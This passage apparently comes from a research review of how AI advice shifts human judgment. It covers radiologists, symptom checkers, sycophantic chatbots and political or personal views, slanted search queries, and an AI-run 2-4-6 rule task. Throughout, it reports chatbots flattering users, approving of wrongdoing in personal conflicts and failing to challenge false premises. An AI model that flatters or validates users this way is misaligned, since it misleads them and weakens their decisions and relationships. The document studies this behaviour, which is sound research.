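Automation neglect also cannot explain why uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a second error, which they call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction partly reflects evidence she has already considered. Suppose she notices a faint shadow and raises her estimate that an abnormality is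 present. The AI then gives a probability of 30%, which is high for a rare abnormality, because of the same shadow. If she treats this as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice and raises her estimate again. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas applying Bayes' rule with correct beliefs would have lowered them.

Kovach and colleagues re-analysed these data and found suggestive evidence of the pattern from their own experiment. Radiologists changed their assessments more when a confident AI contradicted a view they held firmly than when they had been unsure.

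Radiologists also differed in how much the AI helped them, and 48% improved with it. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) used a different measure to re-examine the 227 radiologists and found that they were 0.52 percentage points more accurate with AI. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI.

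Automation neglect may also fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined an AI that hospital radiologists used to detect blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply after its introduction, then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when to rely on it, or they may have developed automation bias and stopped questioning it.

### Choosing a diagnosis

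Like the people guessing ages, participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' mock symptom checker experiment often gave up an opinion they had just stated. When the AI contradicted them, 79% switched diagnosis at least once.

Participants also took longer to make their final choice after a contradiction, averaging 6.0 seconds compared with 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. Extra time was a sign of resistance for Edwards and Smith's participants, but here nearly half of the contradictions ended in a switch, so participants can't have spent all of the extra time looking for objections. In the age experiment, people who took longer after seeing the advice also changed their estimates more, although moving a slider itself takes time.

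The two experiments differ more in how agreement affected confidence. It clearly raised confidence in a diagnosis but did almost nothing for people who were already fairly sure of someone's age. This may be because the symptom checker gave two or three sentences connecting the patient's symptoms to the diagnosis, which might have given even participants who had already chosen it a new reason to believe it. The advice in the age experiment ("More likely Over 21") gave no reasons. Payment may also have mattered, because the age experiment paid participants for accurate probabilities, while nothing discouraged participants in the diagnosis experiment from overstating their confidence.

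Reasons would also help explain why the participants who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than in the old one, by 0.24 points on the seven-point scale. The voice giving the advice seems to have mattered less. Half of the recommendations came in a warm, human-sounding voice and half in a flat, mechanical one, and the results did not detectably differ.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged written cases rather than their own symptoms. Someone who hopes her chest pain is only indigestion may find it much harder to accept a contradiction.

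### What a test on questions of identity would need

People change their judgments when an AI contradicts them on questions in which they have no stake. They often give the AI's evidence too little weight, but they also do this when it agrees with them. None of these participants had a reason to want a stranger to be over 21 or a patient to have a particular disease.

Disagreement doesn't always deter people on moral questions either, even though these are closer to their sense of who they are. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgement on one moral dilemma and 37% on another after reading an AI's counterargument. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), people most often chose to consult an adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). Neither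 result shows whether people discount a factual answer because it threatens their identity.

A political version of the age experiment would keep its format but use factual questions on which political opponents want different answers, such as whether the murder rate rose during Barack Obama's presidency. Participants would give a probability, hear which answer the AI rated more likely, and give a probability again. The researchers would compare Democrats and Republicans who started at the same probability and heard the same answer from the AI. Equal starting points are essential because a contradiction moves a belief of 97% by a different amount than a belief of 60%, and people may hold political beliefs more firmly than beliefs about strangers' ages.

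The test would also need cases in which people would be glad to be wrong, such as a Democrat who reluctantly believes that murders rose under Obama or a Republican who reluctantly believes that they fell. If people change their beliefs more when a contradiction is welcome than when it is unwelcome, the cause is probably a preference for one answer. If they resist welcome and unwelcome contradictions equally, they are just attached to what they already believe, which would be confirmation bias without motivated reasoning.

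Distrust of the AI could still produce the same results, for instance if Republicans think it leans left. Researchers could ask participants beforehand how accurate they expect the AI to be on each subject and in which direction it might err. Or they could use Thaler's method but present his two sources as AIs, one always right and one always wrong. If participants then trusted welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, a reasonable suspicion of bias could not be the cause.

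Finally, the test would need neutral questions for comparison and a lot of data. Thaler notes that earlier experiments, which gave people informative good or bad news and measured how much they changed their beliefs, had mixed results on whether good news has more effect. Participants in such experiments usually update too little on any news, which can hide a modest preference for what they want to hear. Automation neglect would cause the same problem with an AI.

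## Do agreeable chatbots harden their users' views?

In the age and diagnosis experiments, the AI often contradicted people. Everyday chatbots agree more often, as the one in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment did. People who treat this agreement as evidence, or just enjoy it, could become more confident in what they already thought. Two research teams found signs of this when people discussed politics and personal conflicts. A third team, which studied a much wider range of decisions, found that an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning, even though most of the points it raised supported that leaning.

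### Political views

The political evidence comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes four versions of the conversation. The model had no special instructions in the first version. The researchers instructed it to validate the participant's view in the second and to question it in the third. In the fourth, a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats.

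*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04. The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Rathje and colleagues had expected the uninstructed model to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no statistically reliable effect.

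The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other subjects: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Conlon and Schwardmann write that, across all four subjects, standard models did not affect political attitudes, while models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

Even the validating model would move someone only from 80 to about 83 on a 100-point scale. An effect that small may be why the experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* detected no strengthening.

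An agreeable chatbot typically does two things at once: it gives people facts that support their side, and it tells them that their view makes sense. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the two. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, and others only validated or challenged the participant. Among the chatbots that supplied facts, the agreeable ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. Without facts, there was no difference. Enjoyment, however, depended on validation. People therefore seem to have liked one feature of the agreeable chatbots and changed their attitudes because of another. (Since this comparison was between chatbots arguing in opposite directions, it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the agreeable ones.)

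Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Agreement can be a sign of quality, as in the pharmacist's tablet question, but these chatbots agreed because the researchers had instructed them to. Participants who thought the chatbots were neutral had no reason to discount their answers.

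### Personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 AI models three sets of messages and counted how often each model explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

The first set contained 3,027 requests for advice on personal matters. People who answered them approved in 39% of cases, and the models approved 48 percentage points more often on average. The Decoder reports that the gap ranged from 38 points for the least approving model to 55 for the most. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as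 pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved of 47% of those.

These percentages leave out replies that gave no clear verdict. On the advice requests, a typical model clearly approved or disapproved in only about 885 of its 3,027 replies, so the figures don't mean that nearly nine in ten of all replies endorsed the user. In the Reddit comparison, people's approval rate was zero because the researchers had selected posts that people condemned, but the conclusion held when they used other human judges.

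Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of this approval. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts in which the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot approved of people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other mostly disapproved.

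Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
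| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person. After the chatbot disapproved, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after it approved.

Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a person made a detectable difference to either rating, although people trusted the reply more when they believed it came from a person. Aydin and Malle found a similar separation between trust and persuasion. Approval did have more effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, and many participants described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

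As in the political experiments, people preferred replies that agreed with them. They rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source 6% to 9% more when the researchers compared only AI replies. They were also about 13% more inclined to return to that source with similar questions.

These results show that approval and disapproval have different effects, but not which of them changed people's minds. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group because, they explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chats, the approving chatbot may have made people feel more justified, or the disapproving one may have talked them out of a belief they already held. Chatbots that argued against people's views had sizeable effects in the persuasion experiments, so disapproval probably accounts for at least part of the difference.

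Nobody had also judged who was to blame in the participants' own conflicts. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers steered people towards ambiguous and fairly minor disputes. Some participants may have been right to think they had behaved well, so the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded them to offer an apology they didn't owe. This is less of a concern for the imagined conflicts, because a crowd had judged the behaviour beforehand.

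### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with a chatbot to decisions made without advice. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, drawn at random from thirty. These included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, how much tax someone owes, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but also prices. Most of the decisions could affect participants' pay. The researchers took the decisions from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick ones likely to produce a particular result.

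For each decision, participants read a description, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they were leaning. They then either made their final decision immediately or talked to one of two chatbots first. The baseline chatbot had a prompt designed to make it resemble ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Participants didn't know about this difference.

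The conversations opened with a ready-made message that described the decision and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it, but only 14% of conversations began with an edited version. A typical conversation lasted three minutes, with four or five messages from each side.

The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations relevant to the decisions and used another AI model to identify which came up in each conversation. Human raters checked a sample, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the participant's leaning than when it opposed it. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. It also agreed more than it disagreed, and flattered more than it criticised, in all thirty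 decisions.

#### How they measured polarization

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who first leaned one way and people who first leaned the other. Suppose that without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity send the stranger $2.00 on average and those who lean the other way send $1.00, a gap of $1.00. If the first group sends an average of $1.90 after talking to a chatbot and the second sends $1.10, the gap is $0.80.

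To put dollars, hours and percentages on one scale, the researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely choices vary, among people who had no chat. If that is also $1.00, the change in polarization is:

(1.90 − 1.10) / 1.00 − (2.00 − 1.00) / 1.00 = −0.20

A negative result means that the two groups moved closer together. A chatbot that merely reinforced everyone's leaning would produce a positive one.

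The baseline chatbot's actual effect was −0.22 standard deviations, which means it narrowed the gap between people who leaned towards the higher option and those who leaned towards the lower one. The first group chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than they would have without the chatbot, and the second chose 0.10 higher. The gap without a chatbot was 1.03 standard deviations, so the conversations closed about a fifth of it. People reconsidering on their own can't explain this, because the no-chat group also stated a leaning before deciding.

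Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups apart. Most of the experts (85%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but most misjudged how people would respond to it.

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, but the narrowing was statistically reliable in only 10, even by a lenient standard. There was comparable evidence of widening in only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

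Part of the average effect may be an artefact of three decisions that each had only two options. If nearly everyone who leans towards "yes" would choose "yes" anyway, a chatbot that confused a few of them would shrink the gap without informing anyone. When the researchers replaced these three choices with people's ratings of how certain they were about them, the overall effect fell from 0.22 to 0.14 but remained statistically reliable.

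The measure also describes averages, so the result doesn't rule out that the chatbot hardened some participants' positions. If one in ten people on each side switched and the rest became slightly more extreme, the gap would still narrow.

#### Why choices moved together

More flattery narrowed the gap less, which counts against the possible explanation that people noticed the flattery and reacted against it. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning, and 77% of its considerations did so. With this chatbot, the change in polarization was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Agreement therefore pulled people towards their first leaning, but only enough to cancel the convergence. All 54 commercial models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested on the opening messages were less sycophantic than this version.

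They think choices converged because even an agreeable chatbot mentions points people have missed. Someone who leans towards a large gift has probably thought less about the reasons for a small one, so those reasons may affect her more when she hears them. In one conversation, a participant wanted to keep most of the $1,000 in savings. The chatbot said this made sense, then suggested a less cautious 80/20 split that would give him some of the stock market's gains. He said he liked that "a lot better" and put $200 in the fund, though there is no way to know what he would have invested otherwise.

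Several results support this explanation. On the seven decisions with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which it wouldn't have done if it had only added confusion. The share of supporting considerations predicted the change in polarization better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts, not validation, made views more extreme. Extra thinking time seems an unlikely cause, because convergence was no greater on decisions where people took longer.

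Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that a little flattery may make people more willing to listen, and that people may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise, as they do with advertisements. They didn't test either idea directly.

Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the data editor of the *Financial Times* that AIs tend to push users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment. That would help with a tax calculation, but convergence isn't always an improvement. A cautious saver and a bold investor may both have good reasons to differ from the average, and the same moderate advice from a chatbot could leave each with a choice that suits them less.

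### Feeling surer while changing one's mind

Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how certain they were that their final choice, or something close to it, was the best one for them. They also asked how confident people were that the best choice lay on one side of a dividing line, such as above or below $1.50 for the gift to the stranger. Answers to the second question can show whether people who leaned in opposite directions became more confident in those directions, even if their choices stayed the same.

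The table shows the effect of each chatbot compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence in their direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Errors on decisions with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final choice, decisions with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
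| Certainty about the final choice, other decisions | +0.13 | +0.20 |

People who used the baseline chatbot became more certain about their final choices even as those choices moved away from their first leanings. They may have felt confirmed while the chatbot was changing their minds. The experiment doesn't show whether they noticed the change, because the researchers didn't ask them to recall their first leaning or say what had influenced them. Still, feeling more certain after a conversation is a poor sign that the conversation didn't change someone's position.

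By contrast, the more sycophantic chatbot pushed apart people's confidence about which direction was right, but not their choices. A study had to measure both to detect this hardening without overstating its effect on what people did.

Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the rise in certainty with the baseline chatbot as a sign that people found it informative. They may be right, but the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much without making people more accurate. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and decisions, the sycophantic chatbot's effect on errors fell to 0.04 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. On decisions with no correct answer, it raised certainty reliably more than the baseline chatbot did. Certainty can therefore come from encouragement as well as information, and for the 23 decisions without a correct answer,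 there is no independent evidence that the chatbot improved anyone's choice.

Participants didn't know the chatbot had been instructed to encourage them, so they could have become more confident because they took its reasons at face value, rather than because they were using it to justify views they already held. A clearer test would be to tell some participants about the instruction and see whether their confidence still rose.

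### How much agreement people want

The studies seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy. Rathje et al. and Cheng et al. found that people preferred the agreeable AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline on five-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later decision, though this difference was only marginally reliable. In about 65% of choices, participants kept the same chatbot.

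These results are compatible because the teams made different comparisons. The first two compared an agreeable AI with one that challenged or disapproved of people, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may want some agreement but tire of it beyond a certain point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models near that point, but they didn't test a critical chatbot, so they can't tell from their experiment where it is.

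Participants cared more about which model they were using. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to stay with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o, and rated it as more useful and enjoyable. Before each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they would rather use the AI for this decision or a later one. They wanted it more for complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. People who mainly wanted support would have had little reason to prefer using it for decisions with a correct answer, such as tax calculations.

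Personal advice may be different. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people. Most participants given a choice of response styles preferred sycophantic AI, which Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to feeling understood, not to the quality of the advice. This preference is better evidence than high ratings that people want something besides accurate information from an AI. But it doesn't show that they want help justifying their positions, because wanting to be understood is a different motive.

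Companies may have a reason to make chatbots even more agreeable, depending on which of these preferences they follow. Cheng and colleagues fear that they have one, because people trusted the approving AI and intended to return to it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024, but all the models they tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

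### Why the studies reach different results

None of the three teams found that an ordinary chatbot made people's views more extreme than a neutral conversation or no conversation did. Much of the apparent conflict between their findings comes from comparing different things.

| | Rathje and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four political issues | Conflicts with other people | Thirty decisions, most of them paid |
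| Comparison for the agreeable AI | A chat about pets, or a disagreeable AI | A disapproving AI | No chat |
| Ordinary chatbot tested on people | Yes | No, but a modified one with a similar rate of approval | Yes, with a prompt modelled on ChatGPT |
| Main outcome | Attitudes and certainty | Feeling in the right and willingness to repair | Choices |

The best-tested explanation is that some chatbots had instructions to agree and others didn't. Two teams each compared both kinds within a single experiment. In the political experiments, only models instructed to validate people made their attitudes more extreme. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, adding instructions to agree eliminated the convergence. Both results suggest that sycophancy can entrench people's views, but that ordinary models haven't been sycophantic enough to do so in short conversations about these subjects.

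Cheng and colleagues' live-chat model complicates this, because it approved of people's actions about as often as commercial models do. But their measure of approval doesn't show whether a response is one-sided. It would count the chatbot that told the cautious saver his plan made sense as approving, even though that chatbot went on to suggest putting some of his money at risk. So a model that approves of nearly everything its users do can still change their minds.

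The choice of comparison group matters too, though nobody has measured how much of the disagreement it explains. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot might have looked polarizing if they had compared it only with one that opposed people's leanings. Cheng and colleagues' results might shrink, or even reverse, if they compared the approving chatbot with no advice. They could test this by adding a group that recalls a conflict and rates it without talking to anyone.

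The difference between choices and attitudes doesn't fully explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no hardening. The more sycophantic chatbot affected people's confidence without pushing their choices apart, so ratings can reveal effects that choices don't. But the baseline chatbot didn't push people's confidence apart either, so looking only at attitudes would still have shown no hardening.

People may also respond differently when they have more than a weak leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a preference about a problem they had just read, whereas someone discussing abortion or a quarrel with a friend may have held a view for years. Conlon and Schwardmann think sycophancy could have stronger effects on matters of identity or ego, but this is a guess, because no experiment varied the strength of people's convictions while keeping the chatbot and the subject the same.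 Strong convictions may not be necessary, since Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that AI use may heighten confirmation bias even when people are only guessing a rule about numbers.

Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether moral decisions were different. Using certainty ratings for the three two-option decisions, they found that the gap narrowed by 0.07 standard deviations on moral decisions and 0.16 on the others. The difference between these two figures could have been due to chance, but so could the narrowing on moral decisions. Their evidence that chatbots bring people's views closer together is therefore weakest for moral decisions, which are the most like a personal conflict.

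A quarrel also differs from these decisions because the chatbot usually gets only one side of it. When someone asks how much to send a stranger, the rules of the game show what the stranger stands to gain, and the chatbot can point this out. When someone complains about a sister, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can't mention that the sister apologised if the user leaves that out. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This might explain why approval made people less willing to repair a relationship, but the researchers didn't vary it separately from approval. To test it, they could compare two equally approving chatbots, only one of which asks how the other person saw the argument.

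Everyday use also lasts longer than these conversations. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT EECS, warns that a model's behaviour can change over a long conversation and that people who start to outsource their thinking to it may end up in an echo chamber. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, frequent AI users were no more vulnerable than others. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who used it less. But each participant talked to it for only a few minutes, and it had no information about their past conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks and report that sycophantic AI changed how they approached their closest relationships and made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

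## Do people ask questions that bring back their own opinion?

Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants sent the chatbot a ready-made opening message. Outside the study, people write their own questions, and the wording partly determines the answer. If the pharmacist asks what she would gain by leaving the hospital, the chatbot will mostly list gains. She may weigh each of them fairly and still become more convinced that she should leave, because she never asked about the reasons for staying.

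### Search terms that lean one way

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this question, with 9,906 people. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, then wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. For example, "caffeine health risks" leans towards harm.

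People's search terms tended to lean slightly toward what they already believed. The share of terms that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The correlation between belief and search term ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. This correlation was higher, at 0.34, when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

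Only 8% of that second group said they had written their search term to confirm their belief, and leaving those people out hardly changed the correlation. These answers don't rule out motivated reasoning, since Kunda argued that people seldom notice it in themselves. But confirmation bias alone could explain the slant, because someone who believes coffee is harmful will think of harm first and type "coffee health risks".

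To measure how search terms affect beliefs, Leung and Urminsky had 1,658 people search Google using randomly assigned, opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their search term. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The wording of the terms alone doesn't seem to have caused the gap, because when 251 other people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not detectably differ.

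Another 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to opposite queries instead. The answers came from the old GPT-3.5 model and mentioned the other side, but people's beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which answers they read. The gap was much smaller than with Google for nuclear energy, but larger for crime rates.

The search term could also affect what people did. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had looked up the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had looked up the risks.

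These experiments show how a slanted search affects people, but the researchers chose the slant. In another study, 751 people rated the health effects of caffeine, wrote their own search term, and then searched Google with either that term or "caffeine health benefits and risks". When two people's first ratings differed by one point, their final ratings differed by an average of 0.64 points if they had used their own terms and 0.55 if they had used the broad one. People's own wording helped to preserve their beliefs, but it explains only a small part of why those beliefs lasted. People who give some weight to what they already know will keep part of their first opinion even after a balanced search.

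### Changing the question or changing the answer

One remedy is to get people to search differently. Searching again didn't help in a small study of 130 people, whose final beliefs followed their first ones at least as closely after two searches as after one. Asking people to think about their wording worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to look up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked some of them beforehand how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term. The beliefs of the benefits and risks groups differed by 0.87 points with this prompt and 1.67 without it.

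The prompt halved the effect, but someone had to give it before each search. Some chatbot users do something similar on their own. One person quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) asks open questions that don't hint at a preferred answer, so that the chatbot can't predict what they want to hear. This takes some self-awareness, because people have to notice that a question hints at an answer before they can reword it.

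The other remedy is to broaden the answer. In one study, 793 people wrote their own question about how age affects mental abilities and put it to a custom chatbot built on ChatGPT. Half used a version told to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and half used a version told to cover pros and cons and several perspectives. Both versions had the same length limit. People who read the broad answer rated older people's mental abilities higher, at 3.98 on average compared with 3.40. They found their answer as useful and relevant as the other group did, which is hard to explain if they had mainly wanted support for their existing opinions.

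Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than changing the user, but they never tested the two remedies against each other in one experiment. Their chatbot study measured beliefs only after the answer, so it shows that broad answers shifted the average belief but doesn't show that people who started on opposite sides came closer together. The practical argument for broad answers is stronger, since they also reach people who don't realize their question is slanted. But broad answers don't help someone who wants the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower, and on a subject with a lot of misinformation online, they may expose some people to more of it.

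Some AI systems already broaden questions. When Leung and Urminsky typed "nuclear energy is good" into Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing, it searched for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. But Bing didn't do this consistently, and the search term still affected people's beliefs about caffeine.

Later models don't reliably correct slanted questions either. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions with five strengths of wording, from a neutral query to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims and agreed more often as the wording became more insistent. These averages probably overstate the danger to sincere users, because the two strongest wordings asked for writing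 that supported the claim, and people who ask for that have already chosen a side.

Many chatbots now search the web, so a user's mistaken idea can affect the search even if she never types a search term. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with questions about fictional people and events, some of which included a wrong hypothesis from the user. The wrong hypothesis lowered the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models by 42 and 44 percentage points and made their searches much less likely to find documents supporting the right answer. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so how much a slanted question distorts the answer depends heavily on the model.

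The accuracy of another model, GLM-5, fell by 21 points even though its searches found opposing documents just as often as before, so broader searching would not have fixed its answers.

### The 2-4-6 task

A classic experiment shows how people can mislead themselves through their choice of what to test. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed it. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

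The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Only six students got it right the first time, and 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers went up in twos. A student with that idea might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times. Any set that goes up in twos also increases, so she would never hear "no" while she tried only sets that fit her idea. To find her mistake, she had to try a set that broke her own rule, such as 2-4-7, and hear "yes" again. The six successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while those who got it wrong averaged fewer than four.

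Psychologists often cite the task as proof that people look for confirmation. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that the students were using a positive test strategy, a sensible general habit of checking cases where you expect the answer to be yes. This strategy often exposes mistakes. If the real rule had been "three even numbers", a student who tried 1-3-5 to test her guess that the numbers go up by two would have heard "no". The strategy fails in Wason's task because every set that fits the student's guess also fits the true rule.

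### When the AI picks the examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of this task in which an AI supplied the sets. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The AI, GPT-5.1, then gave them only two new sets, one at a time, and they answered again after each.

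The AI had five versions. The confirming version chose sets that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who thought the numbers went up in twos. The disconfirming version chose sets that broke the guess but fitted the true rule, such as 2-8-14. A third version took sets of even numbers from a random list, whatever the participant said. The default version had no instructions on how to choose sets. The fifth version had instructions to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule. The table shows results for the other four.

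| How the AI chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the default chatbot were almost always wrong about the rule at the end, yet more confident than at the start. Most people who saw random examples were wrong too, but their confidence had fallen sharply, so they knew they hadn't found the rule.

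The difference between random examples and the default chatbot is large and statistically reliable. The evidence is weaker for the comparison that would best test the theory, between the confirming and disconfirming versions. They clearly differed in their effect on confidence, but the gap between their discovery rates (8.4% and 14.1%) could have been due to chance. The disconfirming version may have done poorly because its examples ruled out too little. Someone who sees 2-8-14 has to give up "goes up in twos" but can move to "goes up by equal steps", and with only one more example to come, may never get to "all even". A random set such as 10-4-22 rules out both wrong ideas at once.

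Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming versions were statistically equivalent. But for discovery, their test allowed a difference of up to 12 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate, so it is safer to say that both did badly.

Dropout was also uneven. A final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of people who saw random examples and 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. If frustrated people gave up, random examples would look more helpful than they were. But this can't explain the main result, because about 25% of the random group would have found the rule even if all the missing people had stayed and failed.

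### Why the average belief stands still

Batista and Griffiths designed the experiment to test a mathematical argument about people who follow Bayes' rule. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that the true rule is "even numbers going up in twos" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers". When the AI asks for their guess, 60 name the first rule and 40 name the second. The AI then picks an example that fits each person's guess, but the people assume the example comes from the true rule.

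The 60 people who named the first rule all see a set going up in twos. Suppose one in five sets of even numbers also goes up in twos. Then 8 of the other 40 people see such a set, and 32 see one that doesn't go up in twos. By Bayes' rule, the 68 people who saw a set going up in twos should now be 88% sure of the first rule (60 out of 68), and the other 32 should rule it out. Everyone is now surer whether the first rule is right, but the average belief in it is still 60% (68 people at 88% and 32 at zero).

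In symbols, let d₀ be the first example, h a possible rule and p(h | d₀) a person's belief in it. She states a rule h*, which she picks with probability p(h* | d₀), and the AI draws a new example d₁ from p(d | h*). She then updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

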